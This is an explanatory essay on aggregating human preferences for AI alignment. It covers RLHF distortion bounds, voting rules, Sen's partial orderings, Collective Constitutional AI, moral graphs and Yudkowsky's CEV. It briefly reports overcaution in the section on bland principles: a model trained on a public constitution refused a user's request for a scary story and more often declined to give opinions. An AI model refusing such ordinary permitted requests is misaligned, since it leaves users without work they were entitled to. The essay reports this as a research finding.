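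*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including one of the original authors, shows that this case is less typical than it looks. The paper studies RLHF with limits on how extreme the scores can be, and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the starting model gives. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to βB, where B is the largest such mismatch on a logarithmic scale. B is about 2.3 if no answer is more than ten times as common in one set as in the other, and 6.9 if the limit is 1,000 times, so a hundredfold increase in the mismatch only triples B. With no mismatch, standard RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The paper's summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users disagree. Developers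 can often protect users' average benefit by comparing answers that the model gives, without a new aggregation rule.

Neither result justifies using the average. Distortion measures the loss in an equally weighted sum, assuming that everyone's benefits lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same β. In this model, someone who answers decisively about small differences looks like someone with more at stake. The bounds therefore help a designer choose a training method once the weights and units are settled.

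A good average can also hide a bad result for some people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the NLHF guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it. They give a method that achieves the same bound for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the answer depend on which groups a user belongs to. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The designer has to list the groups before training, and the guarantee does not cover any others.

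### Near-duplicate answers

Hardly anyone disputes independence of clones, a condition that the Borda rule fails, since ten paraphrases of an answer should not count as ten separate reasons. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard RLHF fails a version of this condition for near-duplicates, and they propose a fix.

Their method represents each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their example, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer gives the copy a weight of about 0.395 and reduces the original's to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall slightly,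 to 0.34 and 0.24.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate answers moved the highest average score from descriptions of romance to descriptions of art under the standard method, but barely changed the scores under the new weights. The test shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers do not claim to know how common it is in real training data.

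The designer still has to decide when two answers are similar. In the 24-person example, suppose A and B take up equal shares of the space. B then wins if C's share is less than half, and A wins if it is more. C's share depends on how the designer turns text into points, how she measures distance and where she draws the boundaries of the space. Procaccia and colleagues say that other weighting schemes could also work. Their guarantee assumes that nobody's opinion changes much between neighbouring answers. This assumption could fail if adding the word "not" to an answer hardly moves its point. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, which need no measure of distance, but Halpern and colleagues note that even very close near-copies can.

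A rule can also satisfy a condition in theory and violate it once developers build it into a model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters and examine whether a reward model must prefer an answer that every principle favours. Models that compute all their scores from shared parameters can fail this test, as noted earlier, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width, can fail it too. For the simplest reward models, they restore the guarantee by spreading the comparisons evenly over all the ways in which answers can differ. Whether a model meets even a condition as weak as unanimity may therefore depend on how developers sample the comparisons.

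### Letting the group choose the rule

If several rules satisfy the conditions, designers could ask the people concerned to vote on which to use. But somebody also has to choose the rule for counting those votes, and so on without end. The regress would stop if some rule always won the vote when it was used to count the votes.

Suppose the 24 people vote on whether a second place should be worth 0 points, half a point or 1 point. They know that these rules would select goals A, B and C respectively, so they rank the rules as they rank the goals. Each rule therefore wins if the organisers use it to count the ballots, so the vote confirms whichever rule they started with.

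Each of these rules loses to one of the others when only those two are on the ballot. With two options there is no middle place, so all three ways of counting amount to a simple majority vote. Fourteen people prefer B to A, so the rule with 0 points loses to the rule with one half. Because the majority preferences form a cycle, the rule with one half loses to the rule with 1, which loses to the rule with 0.

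The economist Semih Koray asked which voting rules would always choose themselves when used to pick from a list of rival rules. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000), he considered rules that always name one winner, treat the options alike and pick any option that everyone puts first. With three or more options, the only one of these rules that choose themselves from every list are dictatorships. A dictatorship chooses itself because the dictator prefers the rule that gives him what he wants. Koray and Arkadii Slinko later showed that other rules can choose themselves if a constitution first bars inefficient rivals from the list. This ends the regress of using rules to choose rules, but it relies on a constitution that the vote did not produce.

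Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied the same question for thresholds in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). People in their model expect to vote on many future changes, and they differ in how likely they are to favour change. Those who usually prefer the status quo want a high threshold. A threshold is self-stable if no other threshold can win enough votes under it to replace it. If everyone is equally likely to favour change, simple majority is best for all of them and is self-stable, so the regress stops there for a good reason.

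When a group votes on its own voting threshold, many thresholds can also be stable, so the final one depends on where the group starts. Suppose that 60 of 100 people think a new principle for an AI should need 70 votes, the other 40 think it should need 51, and everyone prefers thresholds closer to their favourite. If the threshold starts at 51, the 60 can vote to raise it. If it starts anywhere from 61 to 70, it stays there, because neither side has enough votes to change it.

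If thresholds below one half are allowed, there may be no stable threshold. Suppose 50 people want any 40 people to be able to add a principle, and the other 50 want to require 45. Each half can overturn the other's threshold as soon as it takes effect. Barberà and Jackson therefore also consider constitutions with two thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the first. In the earlier group, requiring 61 votes for a change would protect an ordinary threshold of 51. Most real constitutions have a special procedure for amendments, but someone has to set the second threshold, which determines whether the first can last.

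*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose a rule from the data instead of by a vote. The procedure splits the voters at random into two halves, applies each candidate rule to both halves and measures how much the two rankings differ. It repeats this over many splits and picks the rule whose rankings differ least on average. The idea comes partly from peer review. At two editions of a leading AI conference, separate panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers, which many took as a sign that the decisions were arbitrary. When the voters' rankings are noisy estimates of one true order, the procedure tends to find the rule that is statistically best for recovering that order.

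Consistency gives limited help in choosing a rule when people disagree about values. Suppose 24,000 people hold the same mix of rankings as the 24. Random halves of such a large group are nearly identical, so scoring with 0, one half or 1 point for second place gives the same ranking in both halves practically every time. All three rules are almost perfectly consistent, yet each chooses a different winner (A, B or C). Consistency shows how sensitive a rule is to who happened to take part, and a larger sample reduces that sensitivity under any of the rules.

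The designer also makes several choices before the procedure starts. A rule that ignored the votes and always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues admit only rules that treat all options and all voters alike. Treating all voters alike excludes any rule that gives a small group the same total weight as a large one. They count a tie as half a disagreement, since otherwise a rule that declared everything tied would win. They also have to choose the list of candidate rules and the measure of distance between rankings. They set out conditions that a good method of picking rules should meet, and prove that two of these conditions are incompatible with others that their method satisfies. Arrow found a similar conflict between conditions on the rules themselves.

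## The view that an AI should act only on what survives every reasonable weighting

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum of people's benefits but leaves the weights open. Designers who cannot defend one exact weight may still be able to defend a range. They might agree, for example, that a group's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.6. A range can be enough if the AI acts only on conclusions that hold for every weight in it.

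The designers first decide which weights they consider reasonable, or *admissible*. They then rank policy A above policy B only if A has the higher weighted total at every admissible weight. If A has the higher total at some of these weights and B at others, the pair stays unranked. The result is a *partial ordering*, a ranking that is consistent but may have gaps. It cannot contain a cycle, because if A beats B and B beats C at every admissible weight, A also beats C at every one.

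The economist Amartya Sen developed this approach in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970). He observed that economists had assumed either that people's benefits are fully comparable or that they are not comparable at all, and he worked out a continuum of assumptions between the two. At one end, every possible weight is admissible, so A ranks above B only if every group prefers it (the rule of unanimity). At the other end, only one weight is admissible, and the designers can rank every pair of policies that do not tie.

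### How a narrower range settles more questions

Suppose two groups have weights w and 1 − w, and designers compare a new policy, V, with policies X, Y and Z from the earlier example.

| Policy | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |
| V | 6 | 5 |

Both groups prefer Y to V, so Y ranks above V whatever the weights. The designers can settle the other five comparisons one at a time by narrowing the range of weights.

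| Admissible values of w | Verdict added |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Y is better than V |
| 0.3 to 0.65 | Y is better than X |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Y is better than Z |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | V is better than X |
| 0.46 to 0.55 | V is better than Z |
| 0.51 to 0.55 | X is better than Z |

The designers need to check only the two ends of each range, because the gap between two weighted totals changes at a constant rate as w rises. When the range is 0.4 to 0.6, Y is the best of the four policies at every weight in it, so the designers can adopt Y without agreeing on how V, X and Z compare.

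The same method helps when nobody knows exactly how to compare the two groups' units of benefit. Suppose the designers know only that one unit of group 2's benefit is worth between two-thirds of a unit and one and a half units of group 1's. With equal concern for both groups, this is the same as a w between 0.4 and 0.6, so they can still choose Y. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined losses. If, for illustration, Nero gained 100 units and 100,000 other people lost 1 unit each, the fire would be an improvement only if Nero's units counted more than 1,000 times as much as anyone else's. We can reject a ratio that high without knowing the exact one.

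Other economists have built partial orderings without a fixed range of weights. In *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, Blackorby (1975) gives people more weight on the pairs of options where they feel more strongly relative to some norm. This also produces a nested sequence of partial orderings.

Gaps in a ranking need not prevent a reasoned choice. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. With admissible weights from 0.3 to 0.65, Y and Z are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two disasters, the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may be unable to rank the two however carefully he thinks, yet be sure that either is less bad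 than the destruction of all of Iraq. Sen argues that Ashraf's reasoning is then complete, and that he can sensibly prevent either one. In other cases the gap is tentative, and more information or thought might close it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Designers can apply the same test to approval ratings. If a principle has at least 60 per cent approval in each of two groups, as P1 and P3 do in the table of five principles, it also has at least 60 per cent in any weighted average of the two.

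Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution used a similar test. Huang and colleagues multiplied each statement's approval rates in two opinion groups and, in effect, kept the statements whose product was at least 0.723. Neither rate can be above 1, so every statement that passed had at least 72.3 per cent approval in both groups, and therefore in any weighted average of them. This was stricter than requiring 72.3 per cent approval in each group, because a statement equally popular in both needed about 85 per cent to pass.

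The participants submitted 1,127 statements. Before adding a statement, they had to vote on 30 others, or on all of them if there were fewer. The organisers supplied 21 starting examples, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. The organisers cut the submissions to 275 by hand, rewriting statements where possible instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. They removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because training a chatbot on a principle cannot give it that ability.

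The software that formed the two opinion groups first used principal components analysis to place people on a two-dimensional map, where those who voted alike tended to be close together. It then used k-means clustering to divide the map into groups around central points. Participants cast an average of 34 votes each, so each person's place on the map depended on a small share of the statements.

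Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The median was 0.70, so fewer than half the statements passed. Three people then merged similar statements by hand. For example, they reduced ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. Without this step, an idea could have gained weight in training just because several participants had typed it. The team also reworded the statements as instructions, most of which began "Choose the response that". According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own constitution.

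Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model did better on all nine dimensions of the social bias test, including age, disability and religion. But it matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

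Some answers differed more noticeably. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model said no and cited the evidence, while the other said it had no view. The public model also said that dogfights to the death should be banned, while the other changed the subject. These examples show that the constitutions can affect behaviour, but not how often, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences. They had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

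### Constitutions from people's reasons

Later work has looked for ways to handle far more people than could take part in an online vote. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Grounded Constitutional AI. It starts from the reasons annotators gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and from survey answers about how AI should behave in general. An AI model rewrites these as candidate principles, software groups the similar ones, and the model summarises the five most central principles in each group.

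The method scores principles from the annotators' reasons by how well they predict the annotators' choices. It scores principles from the survey by how close together the statements in their group are, which Bell and colleagues use as a rough stand-in for consensus. The researchers combined the five best principles of each kind into a constitution. They then showed 51 people this constitution and one that an older method had inferred from choices alone. Forty preferred the new constitution for governing AI in the United States, ten preferred the other, and one had no preference.

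This is weaker evidence of agreement than the 2023 experiment produced, at least for individual principles. Statements can be close together because a few people made the same point in similar words, even if everyone else would reject it. Bell and colleagues warn against treating the scores as public support, and say developers should check the principles with the people concerned before training a model on them.

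### Asking which value is wiser

A *moral graph* is a map of values whose links show which of two values people consider wiser in a given situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, made one with 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what an AI should consider when answering the question.

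If participants began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a card describing the value behind those choices. One person might want the AI to help the girl make her own decision, while another might want it to help her find someone with more life experience.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added a link between the two values for that kind of situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, out of 3,570 possible pairs, so most pairs had no direct comparison. The researchers also omitted about 4 per cent of cases because they could not resolve the conflict, and ignored the links in one small cycle.

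Developers still use numbers when they choose a value for the AI to act on. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages. It gives a value a high score if people consider it wiser than other high-scoring values. As participants added links, "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. Each link also depends on a threshold of one half, so up to half of the voters may disagree with it.

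Participants liked the process, and 89 per cent thought their own value ended up in a fair position. But GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they do not know how much.

### A shortlist of policies

When designers cannot agree on a welfare function, they can look for a few policies that cover all the candidates. Kim and colleagues call a set of policies a portfolio if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one of them comes close to the best available power mean. In the earlier example, the best single policy is Q, which can fall 20 per cent short of the best available mean. The best pair is P and R, and the better of the two never falls more than 8 per cent short.

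To build a portfolio for 12 people that stays within 10 per cent of the best score, the algorithm starts at a p of about −24. At that p, the power mean is at most about 11 per cent above the smallest benefit, so the best policy there is also nearly best at every lower p. The algorithm then raises p for as long as it can guarantee that the policy stays within that 10 per cent margin. When it no longer can, it adds the best policy at the current p, and it repeats this until p reaches 1.

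Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of policies this requires. The limit rises with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards but does not depend on the number of people. Reducing the permitted shortfall from 10 to 5 per cent roughly doubles the limit.

They also tested the method on a health programme in India that sends mothers automated voice messages but has only enough staff to telephone some of them. Among the policies they had trained for choosing whom to call, one came within 8 per cent of the best score at every p, and a set of two came within 2 per cent. No portfolio in their three test settings needed more than ten policies.

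The programme's staff would still have to pick one policy, but they could compare the policies' effects on people of different ages and levels of education. Most people would find that easier than choosing a value of p. However, the portfolio covers only disagreements about how much priority to give the worse off. It depends on giving everyone equal weight and measuring their benefits in common units.

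### Choosing the range and drawing the groups

Critics can object that the admissible range is a choice. In the four-policy example, lowering one end of the range from 0.4 to 0.35 removes the verdict that Y is better than Z. Seth Baum's argument therefore applies here too, since somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable.

But people may find it easier to agree on a range than on a number. If one designer accepts weights from 0.4 to 0.55 and another accepts 0.45 to 0.6, they can use 0.4 to 0.6 and still adopt Y. A range that is too wide leaves questions open, while one that is too narrow can lead the AI to act on a judgment that some reasonable people reject. Designers can show how each verdict depends on the range by publishing the limits within which it holds.

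The boundaries between groups are harder to defend. Politicians sometimes gerrymander electoral districts to favour their own side, and designers could do something similar with opinion groups. Suppose 140 of 200 people approve of a principle and 60 do not, and the principle needs 60 per cent approval in each of two groups of 100. If each group contains 30 opponents, the principle passes with 70 per cent in both. If all 60 opponents are in one group, the principle fails because only 40 per cent of that group approve, even though everyone in the other group does.

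The number of groups also matters, especially when designers multiply the groups' approval rates together. A statement with 90 per cent approval in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. It passes a cut-off of 0.723 with two or three groups but fails with four.

In Anthropic's experiment, an algorithm sorted participants into groups, which makes deliberate manipulation harder. But the groups still depended on which statements people voted on. A list with many statements about animals, for example, would tend to divide participants by their views on animals. Huang and colleagues think their 21 starting statements made little difference to the outcome, since participants supplied most of the final pool.

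Groups based on overall voting patterns can also hide a minority. Suppose 5 per cent of each opinion group belong to a religious minority that strongly objects to a statement, and everyone else approves of it. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy, so they could not check for cases like this.

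One remedy is to keep only principles that pass under many reasonable ways of drawing the groups. This applies the original idea to group boundaries as well as weights, and would make gerrymandering much harder. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised data and code, so other researchers could try it. But each additional grouping can only remove principles from the list, and if designers treat every person as a separate group, they again require unanimity.

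### Agreement on bland principles

People may agree on a principle only because it has little content. Under the public constitution, the grader model was instructed to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and other principles favoured the most "worthwhile" or "acceptable" response. Two people can both vote for a principle about good qualities while disagreeing about which qualities are good. Klingefjord and colleagues call such principles "vague or vapid".

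The charge is only partly fair, because other principles on the list were specific enough to matter. One called for answers that suit people with disabilities, whom Anthropic's own list did not specifically mention. Another favoured the response that was "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. Broad approval had produced a specific rule, though perhaps not one that participants would have wanted applied to that request.

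A bigger problem is that principles can conflict even when everyone approves of each one. The constitution also favoured the most creative and most helpful responses, and both principles would support writing the story. Huang and colleagues did not ask people how to balance such principles, so the model's training determined their weights instead of the vote.

The survey by Bell and colleagues suggests that people care about this balance. When 50 participants rated principles one at a time, they agreed about equally with those from both constitutions, averaging 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. Yet four out of five people who saw the two constitutions as a whole preferred the same one, often because it emphasized safety, ethics or fairness more. People may therefore agree with each principle in a constitution without supporting the constitution as a whole.

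The moral graph deals with some of these conflicts by attaching values to situations. A model might put honesty first when it reports a medical fact and tact first when it comforts someone. This works only if people agree about the situation, and it requires many more judgments than a short list of principles does.

### What the AI does about open questions

An AI that receives no verdict usually keeps its default behaviour, as it does when no proposal reaches a threshold. Sen's account would instead allow it to choose between options that nobody can rank. He recalls the fable of Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better. Either haystack would have been better than starving, and an AI could similarly adopt any maximal policy instead of doing nothing.

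Over a series of choices, however, this freedom can lead to a bad result. With admissible weights from 0.3 to 0.65, Y and Z are unranked, and so are Z and V. An AI could switch from Y to Z and later, if Y was no longer on offer, from Z to V, which is worse for both groups than Y. The AI could avoid this by recording the options it has given up and never accepting anything that ranks below one of them.

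Beltoft and colleagues want constitutions to record lasting disagreements. They would mark a provision as contested only if the dispute persists after informed discussion, divides groups rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The constitution would then contain a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing, all drafted by the same body. Developers could use the main text by default and a minority text in some settings, have the AI present several views, or refer the decision to a person. The main text would still have the advantage of being the default, but its opponents could try to replace it at the next review. Readers could also see from the record whether one group's position was always in the minority text.

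None of these methods removes conflicts in which one side has to lose. Klingefjord and colleagues expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the moral graph, and suggest either separate models for different people or a vote. A vote would need the weights and thresholds they had hoped to avoid.

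## The view that any of several good outcomes is enough

Designers could accept that their weights and thresholds affect an AI's goals. If every reasonable setting led to a good set of goals, they might not mind choosing one somewhat arbitrarily. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) takes roughly this view of CEV, his proposal that an AI act on people's idealised wishes.

### What CEV weighs

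CEV rests on a difference between what people choose and what they want. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky calls the better-informed wish Fred's volition. On harder questions, an AI would have to do what Yudkowsky calls extrapolation, which means modeling how Fred's wishes would change if he knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further in the company of others. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and act only where those wishes were coherent, which depends on five quantities.

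| Quantity | What it measures | Effect on a shared wish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How many people actively support or oppose the wish | Supporters strengthen it and opponents weaken it |
| Strength | How intense people's feelings are, or how settled their philosophy is | Adds to the side that has it |
| Muddle | Self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana but complain about not getting one | Weakens the side that has it |
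| Spread | Unpredictability, such as a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow | Weakens the side that has it |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now | Weakens the side that has it |

At a short distance, people would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before they agreed. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

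These quantities act as weights, but Yudkowsky gives no values for them and no formula for combining them. He says only that 10 per cent of humanity with a strong, unmuddled preference might counter 60 per cent with a minor, muddled one. One could get this result by multiplying each side's share of the population by its strength, from 0 to 10, and its clarity, from 0 for complete muddle to 1 for none. With a strength of 2 and a clarity of 0.5, the larger group scores 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60. With a strength of 9 and a clarity of 1, the smaller group scores 90 and wins. But if a designer capped strength at 4, so that nobody could dominate by caring intensely, the smaller group would score 40 and lose.

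The comparison also works only if the AI can measure different people's feelings on one scale. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a theorem like Arrow's applies to CEV even if the AI knows how strongly people feel. In the comments, Yudkowsky described the choice of scaling factor as "the big issue" in adding up people's benefits. He suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same budget to spend across all decisions. If each member of the smaller group spent 30 per cent of their budget on this question and each member of the larger group spent 2 per cent, the smaller group would win by 300 to 120. This method needs no common unit of feeling, but like rescaling everyone's benefits to run from 0 to 1, it assumes that everyone should have equal influence overall.

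### Why stopping an AI takes less agreement than steering it

Yudkowsky wants agreement to be easier to counter than to create because, as with criminal convictions, a wrong "yes" may do more harm than a wrong "no". He therefore makes distance, muddle and spread weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

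How much agreement the AI needs also depends on how many futures its action rules out. If there are 1,000 possible futures, an AI that rules out ten leaves 990 open. An AI that steers humanity into a particular ten rules out the other 990, so a mistake is far more likely to deprive people of something they would have wanted. Yudkowsky therefore asks for more consensus as the range to steer into narrows, and for less as the range to avoid narrows.

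Two designers could follow all this advice and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose that, after extrapolation, 85 per cent of people would want an AI to end ageing and 15 per cent would oppose it. Both designers count each opponent twice, to make agreement easier to counter, and require support to exceed opposition by 30 points. Both treat the extrapolation as three steps long and reduce the opponents' weight by 5 per cent per step, which leaves about 26 points of opposition. One designer reduces the supporters' weight by 10 per cent per step, which leaves 62 points of support, a margin of 36, so the AI ends ageing. The other reduces it by 20 per cent per step, which leaves 44 points, a margin of 18, so the AI does not. Yudkowsky thinks ageing is about the opposite of what he would choose, so a cautious setting can also lead to a bad outcome.

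The AI is supposed to leave matters alone where people's wishes do not cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by a rogue AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. If it found no agreement even about survival, its programmers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly. In the 2004 version, a young AI that finds too much muddle and spread calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down instead of guessing.

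### Letting the procedure rewrite itself

Yudkowsky does not expect programmers to choose all these settings correctly. In his view, they need only write a first procedure good enough to work out what procedure people would want instead. The AI then switches to that procedure, which may lead to another. For example, the programmers could start by extrapolating only humans, who would decide in the next round whether chimpanzees should have standing.

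Each round has to start from standards that people already have. A person can consider what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, but not what they would mean by it if they were wiser, because that question already uses the word it is meant to define. The better-informed self can then improve the definition again, and with every round that self becomes less like the original person.

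Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days of drafting the paper, and left both positions in the published text. He had first put the rules about agreement and influence into the starting procedure. He then realised he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a "Nice Place to Live", meaning a world people would be happy to live in. He still thought rules requiring broad compromise might suit such a world, but in a starting procedure they could make the programmers' mistakes very hard to undo.

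Suppose the first procedure requires 90 per cent agreement for every change, including changes to the procedure. If 85 per cent of extrapolated people would prefer a threshold of 70 per cent, the threshold stays at 90. Yudkowsky worried that a rule of compromise would be hard to remove, because people would have to compromise even on whether to drop it. He suggested that a sufficiently strong win might allow the procedure to be rewritten completely. He did not say how strong, so the starting procedure still needs a threshold. A low threshold makes errors easier to correct, but also makes it easier for a majority to remove protections from everyone else.

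### Several self-consistent endpoints

The rewriting stops when a procedure would choose itself. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different satisfactory starting points may lead to different endpoints, which he calls self-consistent attractors.

For example, suppose one setting in the procedure can be anywhere from 0 to 1. At each rewrite, people would move a setting below 0.5 halfway towards 0.2, and any other setting halfway towards 0.8. Procedures that start at 0.1 and 0.4 both approach 0.2, so the difference between them disappears. But a procedure that starts at 0.49 also approaches 0.2, while one that starts at 0.51 approaches 0.8. Rewriting therefore makes many differences between starting points harmless but makes a few tiny ones large.

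Yudkowsky thinks the AI could compare the possible endpoints and see whether one is obviously best. If none is, he would accept any of them as long as "we end up in a Nice Place to Live." He adds that small causes with large effects are not new, since a bird singing outside the programmers' window might also change the course of history.

This answer combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

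- Every endpoint that a satisfactory starting point leads to is good.
- Each endpoint is best only by its own standard.
- The differences among good endpoints matter less than avoiding bad ones.

Each endpoint is best by its own standard, but that does not show that any of them is good. Koray showed that dictatorial voting rules also select themselves when used to choose among voting rules. Something else has to make the endpoints good, either the starting point or a check by somebody outside the procedure.

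Whether reducing the risk of disaster matters more than choosing a better endpoint depends on how much the endpoints differ in value. Suppose an AI project has a 30 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0, and otherwise reaches an endpoint worth 80. Its expected value is 56. Reducing the risk of disaster to 10 per cent would raise this to 72, while switching to an endpoint worth 90 would raise it only to 63. Yudkowsky's priorities are right in this case. But if the original endpoint were worth only 10, the expected value would be 7. Reducing the risk to 10 per cent would then raise it only to 9, while switching to the endpoint worth 90 would raise it to 63.

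### Good futures that may differ greatly in value

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the strategy research organisation Forethought, argues that differences between apparently good futures can be that large. It measures value by the gambles that a person should accept. A future has half the value of the best feasible one if a guarantee of it is as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent.

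The essay describes a future in which a hundred billion people live happily, freely and without war, and nature recovers. This future could lose most of the possible value even though most people would call it a good place to live. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation spread across a galaxy might be worth billions of times more than one confined to the solar system. If digital minds can suffer or have rights, a society that treated them as property could be doing a great wrong without its citizens noticing.

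The essay suggests treating a future's value as the product of many factors, so that one serious flaw is enough to ruin it. Moderate flaws also compound. A future that scored 80 per cent on each of five factors would have only 33 per cent of the possible value.

This is a serious challenge to the idea that any good endpoint is enough, but it depends on accepting the gambles. The essay concedes that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, because it implies that a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of many wonderful futures. Someone who refuses that gamble can still agree with Yudkowsky. A narrow target is also not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft, which people build even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

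The choice of endpoint would also matter less if people could revise it later. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to provide emergency help and a few background rules that everyone could understand, and to leave the rest of the future to them. He does not think it should look for the best possible plan. That approach would let people correct a mediocre endpoint, but only while the important choices remain open. *No Easy Eutopia* warns that the first groups to settle space might claim nearly all the resources humanity could ever reach.

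### Coherent aggregated volition

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) proposes a rival method that stays closer to people's present values. He objects that extrapolation can override what a person says. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve, but the AI leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because it predicts that a wiser Fred would be horrified by it. Goertzel applies the same reasoning to a marriage. If the AI found that Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and that he would no longer want to once his unconscious attraction to his mother had weakened, it would leave the marriage out too. Goertzel points out that the verdict might depend on a weighting parameter, so the choice of numbers can matter even for one person.

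His own method looks for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, resemblance to the sets that people hold, and evidence for its beliefs. The designer has to decide how to measure each criterion, how to average the resemblance over different people, and how to weigh the criteria against one another.

Suppose two candidate sets are equally compact and equally well supported by evidence. The first scores 0.9 for resemblance and 0.5 for consistency, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights on resemblance and consistency, the second set wins by 0.75 to 0.70. With weights of 0.7 on resemblance and 0.3 on consistency, the first wins by 0.78 to 0.69. The first set wins whenever the weight on resemblance is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

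Goertzel calls the number of free parameters in his method "a feature not a bug". He expects it to produce a family of goal sets that are all friendly to humans, and he expects people to argue about which settings to use. Saying so is more candid than presenting one result as humanity's will. But he does not prove that every member of the family would be good, and he admits that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's faults than CEV would. In 2012 he restated the idea as coherent blended volition. LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains that readers had confused aggregation with averaging, while Goertzel meant a creative blend of different perspectives. A designer would still have to decide which blends were good.

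Goertzel also gives a reason to doubt repeated rewriting. In experiments with a program for probabilistic reasoning, he repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The program sometimes ended up with beliefs very different from the original ones, even when there was a consistent set close to the originals. He notes that this isn't quite the same as CEV, but a series of changes that each seem reasonable could similarly leave an AI far from what people wanted.

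### Whose standard of good

Someone has to judge whether an endpoint is acceptable, using a standard that the procedure did not produce. Yudkowsky considers giving this job to a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop a disaster but not change the details to suit personal taste.

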